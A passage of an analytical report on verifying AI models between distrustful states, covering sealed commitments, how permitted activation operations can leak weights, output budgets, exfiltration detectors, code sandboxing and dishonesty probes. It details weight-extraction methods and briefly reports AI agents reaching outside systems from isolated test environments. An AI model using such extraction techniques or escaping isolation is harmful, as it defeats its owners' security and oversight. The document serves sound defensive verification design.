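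State A could delay this disclosure with a sealed commitment. It would first send only a hash, *c* = *H*(*r*, *q*), of the request *q* and a long random number *r*. The random number stops State B from hashing likely requests until one matches. State B would then commit to its model by sending a hash of the weights. Once State A revealed *q* and *r*, State B could confirm that they produce *c*, audit the request and run it.

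Most of the benefit comes from State B's commitment, because State B can no longer adjust the committed model once it has seen the question. Verifying that it runs this model is a separate problem. State A's commitment mainly protects State B, by showing that State A did not choose its test after seeing the model's other results. State A could also seal the score that it would treat as a violation, so that it could not change the threshold later. But State B still reads the request before running it, and can use what it learns when it trains a new model. It could also refuse the request after reading it. To discourage refusals, the states could agree that State B must run any request that passes the shared audit software.

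Drawing tests at random from a jointly published library would hide State A's suspicions better, since the draw would have nothing to do with them. The two states could each seal a random number, reveal both, and use the sum to select the tests, so that neither controlled the choice. Suppose the library has *N* tests, *m* of them would expose a violation, and the states draw *k*. The chance of missing the violation is the number of draws that avoid all *m* tests, divided by the number of possible draws:

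P(miss) = C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

If a library contains 1,000 tests and 50 of them would expose the violation, a random draw of 60 misses it about 4 per cent of the time. However, State B can read the whole library before it trains the model. If it prepares so well that only five tests would still expose the violation, the chance of a miss rises to 73 per cent. The library is therefore most useful when passing all the tests dishonestly would be about as hard as obeying the agreement. It also cannot contain tests that State A considers too sensitive to publish, which may include its best questions about weapons.

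State A could submit decoys along with its private tests. If it sent 20 requests on different subjects, and only one reflected a real suspicion, State B would have a one-in-20 chance of guessing which. The decoys would have to be as well made as the real test, so State A would reveal good questions on 19 other subjects. They would also use up computing time and the output budget. If each request returned a count of correct answers, at up to 8 bits per count, State B would have to release up to 160 bits for State A to get the 8 it wanted.

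Repeated inspections would make decoys less effective. Suppose State A always includes its real concern and picks 19 decoy subjects at random from 99 for each inspection. After two inspections, fewer than four decoys on average would have appeared both times. After three, the average number that had appeared every time would be below one, and State B could probably identify the real subject. State A could avoid this by using the same 20 subjects each time, but State B could then prepare its next model for all of them.

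Templates with hidden parameters come closest to letting State B approve a request without learning what it is for. State B would audit the general form of the biology test once: set one component to zero, ask 200 questions, compare the answers with a key, and return the number that match. The five checks depend on the number and length of the questions, but not on their wording or the answers in the key. State B could also run the audit for each layer the template allowed, so it would not need to know which one State A had chosen. State A could then keep the questions, the key and the layer secret from the auditors.

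The computer that runs the model still has to process the questions, so State B could read them from memory if the model ran on its own machines. The parameters would stay hidden only on equipment that neither side could secretly monitor. According to Baker and colleagues, the infrastructure that states have yet to build includes small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure.

Hidden parameters would also give State A new ways to misuse an approved template. It could fill the answer key with guesses about scientific problems its researchers had not solved, then use the count to find out how many guesses matched the answers of State B's model. If it repeated 199 questions whose results it already knew and added one new question, it would learn the model's answer to the new one. State B could reduce this risk by returning only whether the count exceeded a fixed threshold,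 but State A would then find it harder to notice a model that scored just below the threshold.

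## What permitted operations can leak

State B's audit checks for requests that read the weights, but an inspector can also learn weights by choosing a layer's inputs and observing its outputs.

### Copying a matrix through its outputs

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights called a matrix. If *x* is the list of numbers entering the layer, *y* the list leaving it and *W* the matrix, then *y* = *Wx*. Each output is a weighted sum of the *n* inputs:

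*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *W*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an inspector sets *x*₁ to 1 and all the other inputs to 0. Only the first term remains, so *y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁, and the outputs together are the first column of *W*. Setting only *x*₂ to 1 gives the second column. Doing this for each of the *n* inputs gives the inspector the whole matrix.

With small changes to the "truth" example, State A could copy a whole weight matrix. The three neurons the example changes are inputs to a linear layer called the down-projection, in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The layer takes in 14,336 numbers and puts out 4,096, so its matrix has 58,720,256 weights, or about 117 MB at 16 bits each. Instead of setting three inputs to 10, State A would set one to 1 and the other 14,335 to 0, and save the down-projection's output instead of the final scores. That output would be one column of the matrix. Because the layer treats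 each position in the text separately, a prompt with 14,336 positions could use a different setting at each one and yield the whole matrix in a single run. The copy would be exact, because multiplying a weight by 1 and adding zeros causes no rounding.

If State B's policy lets inspectors set, read and save activations in layer 16, every operation in this request passes. The request has no cycles, its shapes fit, and it takes little more compute than an ordinary run. The saved numbers are labelled "activations, layer 16" because the request reads them there. Only the output limit might stop it, and State A could get around a limit on each request by asking for one column at a time, at about 8 kB per column. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, call this kind of theft a composition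 attack because it combines operations that are each authorised. They note that current implementations of secure AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that a company could technically adopt their system while keeping its model parameters secret. To do so, the company would have to add limits that the published design lacks.

State B could forbid State A to set activations. State A might then read the layer's inputs and outputs while the model processed ordinary text. If it arranged the inputs as the columns of a table *X* and the matching outputs as the columns of *Y*, it would have *Y* = *WX*. With 14,336 inputs, none of which is a combination of the others, it could solve for the weights:

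*W* = *YX*⁻¹

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a system that shuffles activations to hide them. The recovered weights are shuffled too, but they work as well as the originals. For the down-projection, State A would need to download 528 MB of inputs and outputs, 4.5 times the size of the matrix, and rounding errors in the activations would make the result less exact.

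Hiding the inputs and allowing only ablation would still leak information about the weights. If State A sets *x*ⱼ to zero and compares the layer's output before and after, the difference is *x*ⱼ times column *j* of the weight matrix. State A would then know the whole column up to a single unknown factor, *x*ⱼ.

State B might also forbid hooks on single matrices and allow them only at the inputs and outputs of larger blocks, whose overall calculation is not linear. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) presents a procedure for recovering the weights of one such block by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. The block is of the same general type as those in Llama. The experiments queried it on its own, not through a complete model. A setter before the block and a getter after it would give State A the access that the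 procedure assumes.

A restricted language therefore keeps the weights secret only if State B also limits which values State A can set, which it can read, and how much data it can take away.

### What outsiders have extracted

Customers of AI companies have obtained some model weights without being able to set or read activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of commercial models through the companies' normal interfaces.

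The final layer is also linear. It turns *h* activations into *l* scores for the next word, where *l* is much larger than *h* (about 128,000 against 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Only *h* numbers determine each list of scores, so after *h* sufficiently different prompts, every further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. An attacker who finds when this begins learns *h*, the width of the model. A standard decomposition of the collected scores then gives *WG*, where *W* is the final layer's matrix and *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

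The companies did not publish all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for the five most likely candidates and let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen words. Carlini and colleagues brought a few words at a time into the top five by giving them a large bonus, then worked out their original scores by comparing them with a reference word. They extracted the final matrix of OpenAI's "ada" model for $4 and that of "babbage" for $12. They also found the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

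Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer. State A would not need such an extension if State B let it set and read activations in the other layers.

Researchers have extracted complete networks, but only small ones. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used only the category that a network assigned to each input, such as "dog" or "car". They needed several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims a method that avoids the earlier method's exponential growth in computing time. That claim may not be settled, because Ito, Miura and Todo ask whether the extraction is "really polynomial" in the title of a paper cited in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model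 Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on small networks do not carry over to language models because language models are far larger, contain components that the attacks cannot handle, and accept only words, whereas the attacks need to make tiny changes to numerical inputs. The last obstacle would disappear if State A could write activations. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights, but that may not hold for an interface that gives inspectors access to the layers.

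### Output budgets

An output budget limits the total amount of data that leaves State B's machines, and it works even against methods of theft that nobody has thought of yet. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB from a data centre that releases only 10 GB.

The same reasoning applies to small secrets. If State A receives *b* bits in total, it could have received at most 2ᵇ different messages. Its chance of guessing a secret can rise by a factor of at most 2ᵇ, because it could have guessed the message at random without receiving it.

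The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the daily budget.

| Daily budget | Down-projection matrix (117 MB) | All of Llama-3.1-8B (16 GB) | A model of 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kB | 322 years | 44,000 years | 2.7 million years |
| 1 MB | 117 days | 44 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 GB | Under 3 hours | 16 days | 2.7 years |

Even the smallest of these budgets would allow about a thousand biology tests a day if each returned a count of up to 8 bits, and a budget of 1 MB would allow a million. State B could therefore set a tight limit without hindering tests that return only counts, although the limit would be too small for State A to collect raw activations.

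AI companies have begun to use such limits to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published when the company launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, describes preliminary controls on how fast data leaves the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues go further by calling for hardware that enforces a fixed maximum rate based on the model's size. Their rule also covers interpretability work, which would happen inside the protected area. The rule depends on the model being much larger than the results that need to leave.

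### How a thief could manage with less

The table gives the time needed for an exact copy, but an approximate copy may be enough for a thief. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that attackers could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion more tokens to restore its performance. That was about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. The model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent.

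If *S* is the size of the model, *c* the factor by which the thief can compress it and *B* the daily budget, the time becomes

*T* = *S* / (*cB*)

At 1 MB a day, compression by a factor of 16 cuts the 44 years for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.7 years, and a factor of 100 would cut it to 160 days. The evidence for the factor of 100 is weaker, because Brown and colleagues infer it mainly from how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B match the originals, and larger models may be harder to repair than the small one they tested. Even so, State B would be unwise to base its budget on the size of the uncompressed file.

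The thief would also have to compress the data on State B's machines before it left. A policy that allowed only simple operations on activations would make this harder, so the language and the budget can support each other.

If State B's model is a modified version of a public one, State A needs only the difference. The LoRA correction described earlier has 64,000 numbers for one layer, or 128 kB, which would take about three hours to leak at 1 MB a day.

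A daily limit would also let State A collect the down-projection in under four months, through inspections that each looked modest. State B could instead set a limit for the lifetime of each model and count requests from all of State A's inspectors against it. That count would still omit whatever State A learned elsewhere, for example by using State B's public chatbot under false names. It should include information revealed by error messages and by the time each answer takes. If State A could distinguish a thousand different delays, each delay could carry about 10 bits, so State B should release its answers on a fixed schedule.

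Some secrets are so small that any useful budget would be large enough to let them out. The number of layers and their sizes would fit in a few dozen bytes. If the policy allowed the decomposition that Carlini and colleagues used, a request could run it on State B's machines and return only the model's width, in two bytes. With NNsight, State A would not need to send a request, because the "meta" version already reveals the width. A page describing how State B trains its models would take about 3 kB. Thiergart and colleagues count research, software and the model's outputs among the assets to protect. A budget of 1 MB a day would let out about 170,000 words of model-written text, or about 60 million words a year.

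### Checking for hidden data

Even within the budget, someone who had tampered with State B's inspection machines could hide stolen data in normal-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose that a separate, trusted server repeat each run with the same random choices and compare the words produced. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, on a service that sends out roughly 1 TB of data a day.

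The comparison is imperfect because small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a word. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested four open models and found at least one mismatch in between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses. The paper's detector therefore adds up evidence over many responses. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as honest traffic still resembles the calibration traffic.

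When attackers did not know the random choices, the detector caught them after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. Attackers who did know the choices could hide data at points where two words were almost tied. On one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector never caught them within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing 16 GB of weights would take about 4 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400.

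Neither method would stop State A from using an approved request to copy the down-projection, because rerunning the request honestly would produce exactly the same numbers and leave no mismatch to detect. Rinberg and Karvonen's team explicitly exclude cases in which a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

### Making the answers less precise

State B can also reduce what each answer reveals, most simply by rounding it. But if State B rounds activations to the nearest whole number, State A can write 1,000 instead of 1 into the down-projection and learn each weight to the nearest thousandth. State B therefore also needs to limit the values that State A may write, or keep only a fixed number of significant digits in each answer.

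Tests by Carlini and colleagues suggest that hiding a model's precise numbers slows theft but doesn't always prevent it. With probabilities for the top five words, they recovered the model's scores to 23 bits of precision, using one query for every four scores. With no probabilities, they still reached 18 bits, at 3.7 queries per score, or about 15 times as many queries. The second method worked because they could still adjust the model's scores and see which word scored highest.

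Rounding a result reduces the information it can carry, but it also hides small effects from State A. If State B rounded the number of correct answers out of 200 to the nearest ten, the result would carry at most 4.4 bits instead of 7.7. If switching off a component then raised the score from 96 to 100, State A would see 100 both times.

Adding random noise has a similar drawback. Suppose the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 5. The noise in the difference between two counts then has a standard deviation of about 7, so State A would struggle to recognise a change of fewer than 14 questions. State A could repeat the test, since averaging *k* answers divides the noise by √*k*, but a thief could do the same. State B could try to prevent this by giving the same noisy answer to identical requests, but State A could get a fresh answer by reordering the questions.

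Noise is a particular problem between states that distrust each other, because State B could choose a "random" number that hides a violation. If State B had to reveal the number afterwards to prove it was honest, State A could subtract it and recover the exact answer. The states could agree to reveal the noise for a random sample of answers and accept that those answers lose their protection. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding artificial dimensions to a model's final layer, so that an attacker overestimates its width. State A could hardly accept this defence, because it would falsify what State A is trying to inspect.

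Totals and averages reveal less than individual values, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend combining results before they leave the protected area. But a minimum group size does not by itself protect individual values. If State A may ask for any total of at least 1,000 values, it can request the sum of the first 1,000 and the sum of the first 1,001, then subtract to get the 1,001st value.

Fixed groups limit what State A can learn from repeated queries. If State B divided the down-projection's 4,096 outputs into four fixed groups and returned only the sum of each, State A could try as many inputs as it liked and would learn only four totals for each column, or 57,344 numbers instead of 58.7 million weights. However, totals also hide where a result came from, which is a drawback for State A. For example, five correct answers out of 200 might be lucky guesses, or the model might know one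 dangerous procedure completely.

The most limited answer is a yes or no, which arms inspectors have used to protect secrets. State A could find a 16-bit weight in 16 answers by asking whether it is above some value and halving the remaining range each time. Recovering the whole down-projection this way would take about 940 million answers, or more than 25,000 years at 100 answers a day.

A few yes-or-no answers can still be valuable. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, send ten yes-or-no questions about each problem to a stronger one, Claude Opus. This recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the questioning itself. On a set of school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve, it then solved 23 per cent with answers from Opus and 19 per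 cent when it answered its own questions. Opus also had the correct solutions in front of it, so the experiment does not cleanly measure how much information from Opus itself leaked. But at ten bits per problem, a limit of 1 MB a day would allow answers on 800,000 problems, and even a small advantage on each could be worth having.

State A can use the same efficiency for inspection. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each at the input to the down-projection, or 458,752 in all. If just one of them suppressed the model's knowledge of biology, State A could find it with 19 yes-or-no answers by switching off half the remaining candidates at a time and asking whether the score rose above a threshold. Real models are unlikely to be this simple. If several neurons suppressed the knowledge together, or switching off half the neurons damaged the model generally, every answer could be "no",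 and State A would have no partial scores from which to work out why.

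## Running code that the inspector wrote

If State A can ask only one question per request, it needs up to 19 requests to find the single neuron that suppresses the model's knowledge of biology, because each request depends on the previous answer. If State B accepts ordinary Python, State A can send the whole search at once:

```
while len(candidates) > 1:
    half = candidates[:len(candidates) // 2]
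    if score_without(half) > threshold:
        candidates = half
    else:
        candidates = candidates[len(half):]
```

The list "candidates" starts with all 458,752 neurons. On each loop, the program halves the list with the same test as before, until one neuron remains. State A then receives that neuron's number.

An engineer could read these six lines in a minute and see that the loop ends, since the list gets shorter every time. Checking them with audit software would be harder, because the program can take 458,752 different paths, one for each neuron it might end on. The program also calls "score_without", a function that State A wrote, so State B must read that function and any code it calls in turn.

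### What the program can reach

State A has to package its program to run on a computer that State A has never used. It can send the source text and name the libraries the program needs, and the server will load its own copies of them. If State A has written extra functions, it can include their full text, so State B has more to read but can see all of the added code. State B should refuse anything in pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, because a pickle file can run code as soon as the server opens it.

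The server then loads the program into a process, a running piece of software with its own area of memory. If the same process holds the model, the inspector's code can read the weights directly from memory, without any of the getters that a graph would have to declare. The permissions of the process determine what else the code can reach. Without restrictions, it can reach a great deal, as in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to Langflow's *Security*, users' code has full access to its main process, the file system and the network, and Langflow does not isolate users who share a process from one another.

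Most of the five checks that State B can make on a graph become much weaker.

| Check | What happens when State A sends a program |
|---|---|
| Policy | The program can call anything in the server's libraries and combine the results in new ways |
| Cycles | State B finds out only during the run, when the program asks for a layer that the model has already passed |
| Shapes and cost | State B can stop the program after an agreed time, but often cannot calculate the cost beforehand |
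| Labels | Information can travel through the program's choices as well as its calculations |
| Output | State B can still count everything that leaves |

The labels fail because of statements like this one:

```
answer = 1 if weight > 0 else 0
```

The program never copies the weight into "answer" or uses it in a calculation that produces "answer", yet "answer" reveals whether the weight is positive. A checker that tracks only calculations would let the result through. A stricter checker would catch it but also reject more harmless code.

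### Garçon and the newer NNsight

Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, ran whatever code researchers attached, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model. Copies of large models are expensive. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about 1 TB of processor memory. With 80 GB per processor, one copy would need at least 13 processors, and ten researchers would need 130.

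Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were arguing for their own design when they called sharing under Garçon unsafe, and they report no case of one user harming another. But their reasoning is sound, because code with free access to a process can alter whatever else that process is doing.

The expense of a separate copy would matter less to State B than to a research group, because State B would probably want to keep inspections away from its working systems anyway. A separate copy also protects State B's other users, but not the weights, which sit in the same memory as State A's code.

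NNsight itself has since moved towards running users' code directly. NDIF's *nnsight*, the project's description of version 0.6.2, sets out how this works:

1. NNsight captures the researcher's code from the tracing context and leaves the block without running it there.
2. It runs the code in a worker thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same process and shares their memory.
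3. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has calculated it.
4. A hook gives the thread the real activations, and the model continues with any changes that the code makes.

In the 2025 design, the researcher's code worked with placeholders that had no values yet, so an ordinary "if" statement could not depend on an activation. The newer design gives the code the actual values, so an "if" statement can depend on them. This makes experiments more natural to write, but State B would no longer have a complete list of operations to check in advance.

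The change also affects the ban on cycles. If the researcher's code tries to access layer 5 and then layer 2, the request fails while it is running because the model has already passed layer 2. Other mistakes can leave a program waiting forever, so State B would need a time limit even for honest inspectors. For example, NDIF warns that code placed after an open-ended loop over the model's generated words will never run, because the loop keeps waiting for another word.

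Some of the newer features would be dangerous if the weights were secret. One lets researchers apply parts of the model by hand, for example by passing a layer's activations through the model's final steps to see which word they would produce. State A could use this to give a layer any input it chose and record the output, which is all it needs to copy the layer's matrix. Another prints a layer's code with a name for each operation. This is harmless for a published model, but it would show State A how State B had built a secret one.

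When a researcher submits several prompts together, NNsight runs the code for each one in a separate thread, one after another. Code for a later prompt can use values from an earlier one, which makes patching convenient but means the threads do not isolate experiments from each other. Two states inspecting the same model would need at least separate processes.

Version 0.8.4, from 2026, keeps this approach. NDIF invites researchers to write "ordinary Python" and says that the same code can run on their own computer or remotely. NDIF does not say in either description what its servers check before running a researcher's code. State B also cannot assume that the protections in the 2025 paper still apply, because some of them depended on the server receiving a graph.

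### What reviewers can miss

State B could insist on reading every program before running it. The Underhanded C Contest shows why this may not be enough. Its organiser, the computer engineer Scott Craver, asks programmers to write code in the language C that looks innocent but does something malicious. For the 2015 contest he worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of attacks with nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

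*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a task that resembles model inspection. Two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that each warhead is real, but a full radiation measurement would reveal secrets about its design. The countries build a detector that compares the measurement with a reference and shows only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write the comparison so that it worked properly in general but accepted a fake warhead under special conditions that the host country could arrange.

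The judges gave more points to short, readable programs. They also wanted the special conditions to be easy for the host to create and unlikely to occur by accident. A fault scored higher if its author could plausibly call it an honest mistake once somebody found it.

Craver received more than 40 entries. About a third relied on "not a number", a value that computers produce for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is above or below a threshold comes out false, so a program that rejects a warhead only when its score is below the threshold will accept one with an undefined score. Reviewers can learn to look for a familiar trick like this. Most of these entries missed the shortlist, partly because experienced programmers are wary of a division with no check for zero.

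The winning program was harder to suspect. It had 66 lines, according to the winner's own account, *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). Two parts of the program used different formats for the same numbers, so the comparison worked on distorted measurements and could accept a warhead with most of its nuclear material missing. Craver found nothing else in the code that looked even slightly suspicious.

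The contest showed that a short, readable program can hide a serious fault, but it did not measure how often reviewers miss one. The judges knew that every entry contained a fault, contestants explained theirs in a separate file, and there were no honest programs for comparison. An experiment to measure the miss rate would give reviewers a mixture of honest and doctored programs and count the faults they missed and the false alarms they raised.

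The winning fault would be much harder to hide in Python, because Python keeps track of each number's format. But undefined values also exist in PyTorch. Suppose State A's program reports a violation only if a score exceeds 0.8. If State B could make the score undefined, the program would report no violation. State A can prevent this by having its program report an error whenever a score is not a valid number.

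In the contest the fault helped the host, but State B's main worry is that State A will hide a route to the weights or the network in its program. State A also supplies the questions, so it could use one of them as a trigger. The program could behave perfectly on the samples that State B tries, then do something else when that question arrives months later. State B could reduce this risk by testing the program on the real questions before the inspection, if State A were willing to reveal them early.

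The review also gives State A reason to worry, because State B's engineers might notice an honest mistake in the program and keep quiet about it. They could then arrange the conditions in which the program gives a false "pass". Several contestants wrote faults that depended on such conditions, including the computer's clock, the number of processors available and the ownership of a log file. State B would have physical custody of the machines in its own data centre, and the inspection experts Craver consulted said that nobody could completely rule out this kind of tampering while the host had such custody.

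State A can pass off a hidden fault as an honest mistake, so it is hard for the states to agree on what should happen when one is found. Suppose State B's reviewers catch 98 per cent of hidden faults. If State A put one in each of ten programs, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. But State A would also have to explain away nine or ten suspicious mistakes, so it might prefer to try only once. The states could agree that any hidden route to secret data ends the inspection, whatever the excuse. State B could then use a harmless bug as a pretext for stopping an inspection that was going badly.

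NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* notes that when the contest was held, there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control, and no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust. State A and State B would need to write such standards, which could, for instance, limit the length of a program, forbid unusual features of Python, and require State A to use libraries that both sides had already examined.

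Approval after a review can also give State B false confidence. OpenMined's PySyft lets outsiders submit Python functions to run on data that they cannot see, and the data's owner can approve each function first. According to a security advisory, Vulners' *GHSA-CFPG-C974-JFHQ PySyft server-side arbitrary Python execution after code approval*, users with few privileges could submit functions to versions up to 0.9.5 that, once approved, ran on the server without adequate validation or confinement. State B should therefore confine a program even if its engineers have read it and found nothing wrong.

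### Barriers around the program

*Executing Python code submitted via a web service* (Jackson, 2017) reviews ways to protect a server from its users' code. Careless code can loop forever, use up the memory or fill the disk. A malicious user might cause these problems deliberately or try to get into the rest of the network. The protections range from restricting the Python language to running the code on separate computers.

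RestrictedPython is software whose policies determine which parts of Python a program may use, but as Jackson points out, it does not create a sandbox. The program still runs on the same computer, with whatever access the permitted features provide.

It is hard to be sure that the permitted features are safe. For example, RestrictedPython is used in django-moo, a server for text-based virtual worlds whose users write programs. Its *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* describes how the developers had to stop programs from using an ordinary Python function to get round the checks on reading an object's attributes. They also removed a leftover from an older version of Python that had given programs a built-in feature even if it was not on the permitted list.

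A list of permitted functions is safe only if every function on it is safe. Hydra's *Execution whitelist*, part of the documentation for a tool that configures Python programs, warns that permitting a function means trusting everything it can do with the arguments it receives. PyTorch has functions that read and write files, so State B could not safely put all of PyTorch on the list. Hydra's developers recommend functions that do only a limited job. If State B followed this advice strictly, State A would have something close to a menu of fixed calls.

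The operating system can impose limits that do not depend on the language. Linux can restrict the files that a process can access, the memory and processor time it uses, and the requests it makes to the kernel. In the strictest mode of a feature called seccomp, the kernel kills a process that tries to do anything except use files that are already open or exit. State B could open one file for State A's questions and another for the answer, then switch on this mode before the program started.

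A process under such tight limits could not run a large model, because it could not control the graphics processors. State B could instead put the model in one process and State A's program in another. The program would request activations and send back any changes, and State B's software would allow or block each exchange. For 200 questions of 100 tokens each, the activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B come to about 164 MB. A 10 GB/s link would transfer them in less than 0.02 seconds.

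PyPy, an alternative version of Python, tried a similar arrangement for ordinary programs. Untrusted code ran in a separate process, and a trusted program decided which files and other resources that code could use. Jackson notes that PyPy's developers called the necessary library "experimental and unpolished", and that work on it seemed to have stalled in 2020. State B would probably have to build its own version. But the arrangement would let State A use any loops and conditionals in its program, while State B limited the program to reading or changing a short list of layers.

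Containers combine several of these operating-system features. A program in a Docker container runs in what looks like its own Linux system, with its own files and a fixed share of memory and processor time. But all the containers on a computer use the same kernel, so a kernel fault such as the one in the eBPF verifier could let a program escape its container. Remote Interview, a company that used containers to run job applicants' code, wrote that Docker "is good for achieving isolation but not so much in terms of security", although it had worked well for the company so far. Job applicants, however, have less motive to break out of a container than an intelligence agency does, and fewer resources.

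A virtual machine has its own kernel. Faults in that kernel matter less, because a program that takes control of it must still get through the software that divides the real computer into virtual ones, though that software can have faults too. In a Jupyter forum discussion, *How to control code executed in Jupyter Notebook*, one contributor argues that an operator who lets people run code can control them only by limiting what the underlying server and process can do. The contributor suggests containers, virtual machines, another computer, or all of them together, and warns that a dedicated attacker can still escape.

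A separate physical computer removes the shared kernel. Jackson judges that running each user's code on its own server, whether physical or virtual, greatly reduces or even eliminates the danger to other users and to the main service. State B could go further and disconnect the inspection computers from every network. Its staff would carry in the program and questions, then check the answer's size before carrying it out. Even if State A's code took over the whole machine, it would have no network connection for reaching State B's other systems or sending data to State A.

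Each of these measures depends on people setting it up correctly. In 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed several cases in which AI agents had reached outside systems from test environments that should have isolated them. State B has good reason to prefer physical disconnection, because a missing cable is easier to confirm than a correct set of network rules.

Even perfect isolation would not stop State A's program from reading the weights if they were in the same machine. The program could compress part of the weights and include it in its answer, and only the output budget would limit how much got out.

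State B can erase the inspection computers after each run, which would prevent State A from leaving altered software on them or storing stolen data for a later visit. The journal Nature did something similar on a small scale in 2014, when it offered readers an interactive demonstration. The service created a temporary container for each reader and deleted its contents when the reader left. It handled more than 20,000 sessions.

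Erasing the disks would do less to prevent gradual theft, because a program that remembered nothing between runs could still steal the weights if State A's input included a number specifying which piece to send next. It may also fail to remove changes to the permanent software inside processors, network cards and other components. If State B suspected such changes, it might have to keep the machines for inspections only, or destroy them.

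State A would want its own program erased too, since the code reveals its methods. It could confirm that State B had kept no copy only if the inspection took place on a computing cluster that both sides had secured.

### Offering calls and code on the same server

State B can give some inspectors more freedom than others. NEST, a simulator for networks of nerve cells, has a server that lets people use it from another computer. By default, they can only make calls from a fixed list. In one example, a user makes separate calls to create 1,000 simulated neurons, connect them, run the simulation and get the number of signals recorded.

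The owner can also allow users to send complete Python scripts. A script can run the same experiment in one request and return only the final count. NEST's developers warn that this opens the computer to remote code execution. If the owner accepts the risk, the server passes each script through RestrictedPython and gives it access only to NEST and any other libraries the owner has named. The owner can switch off this protection, but only as a separate decision.

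State B could copy this arrangement, with fixed calls for routine inspections and scripts for the few tests that need them. Its fixed calls would have to be stricter than NEST's, one of which returns the source code of any function on the list. NEST's developers could allow this because they were protecting computers, and the simulator those computers run is public.

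## Which hypotheses each design lets an inspector test

State B takes on more risk if it accepts scripts as well as fixed calls, so State A would have to argue that scripts can expose violations that simpler requests would miss. Whether scripts can do this depends on what State A suspects, because showing that a model fails a biology test on purpose takes different tools from showing that it secretly favours one government.

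### What each method needs

In this section, a small graph language lets a request run prompts, read and replace activations at permitted places, do arithmetic on them, and average, compare and count the results. A large language, such as NNsight's in 2025, also supports gradients, training and fixed-length loops.

| Method | What State A does | What the interface must allow | Simplest design that can express it |
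|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Compares a layer's activations on two sets of prompts | Reading the layer and averaging | Small graph language |
| Linear probe | Scores activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a reply is a lie | Reading, multiplication and labelled examples | Small, if averages are enough to build the probe; otherwise large |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another to see which of them matter | Reading and replacing | Small |
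| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into thousands of features that people can try to name | Multiplication by a large table, which somebody must first train | Small to use it; large to train it |
| Gradients | Calculates which words or activations influence a result most | The backward pass | Large |
| Adaptive search over prompts | Writes each new prompt in light of earlier replies | Many rounds, with text as output | Small, with a request for each round; code to send an open-ended search at once |
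| Fine-tuning | Trains the model briefly to bring out a hidden skill | Gradients, changes to a copy of the weights, and examples of correct answers | Large, or fixed calls for training |
| A method nobody has invented yet | Unknown | Unknown | Small or large if it uses only permitted operations; otherwise code |

The simplest linear probe does not need a training loop. State A supplies examples of honest and dishonest replies, and the graph averages one layer's activations over each group. If the averages are *m*ₕ for the honest replies and *m*_d for the dishonest ones, the probe is the difference *w* = *m*_d − *m*ₕ. For a new reply with activations *x*, the graph calculates

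*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

and a high score suggests dishonesty. State B could keep *w* and all the activations on its own machines and return only the number of replies that score above a threshold.

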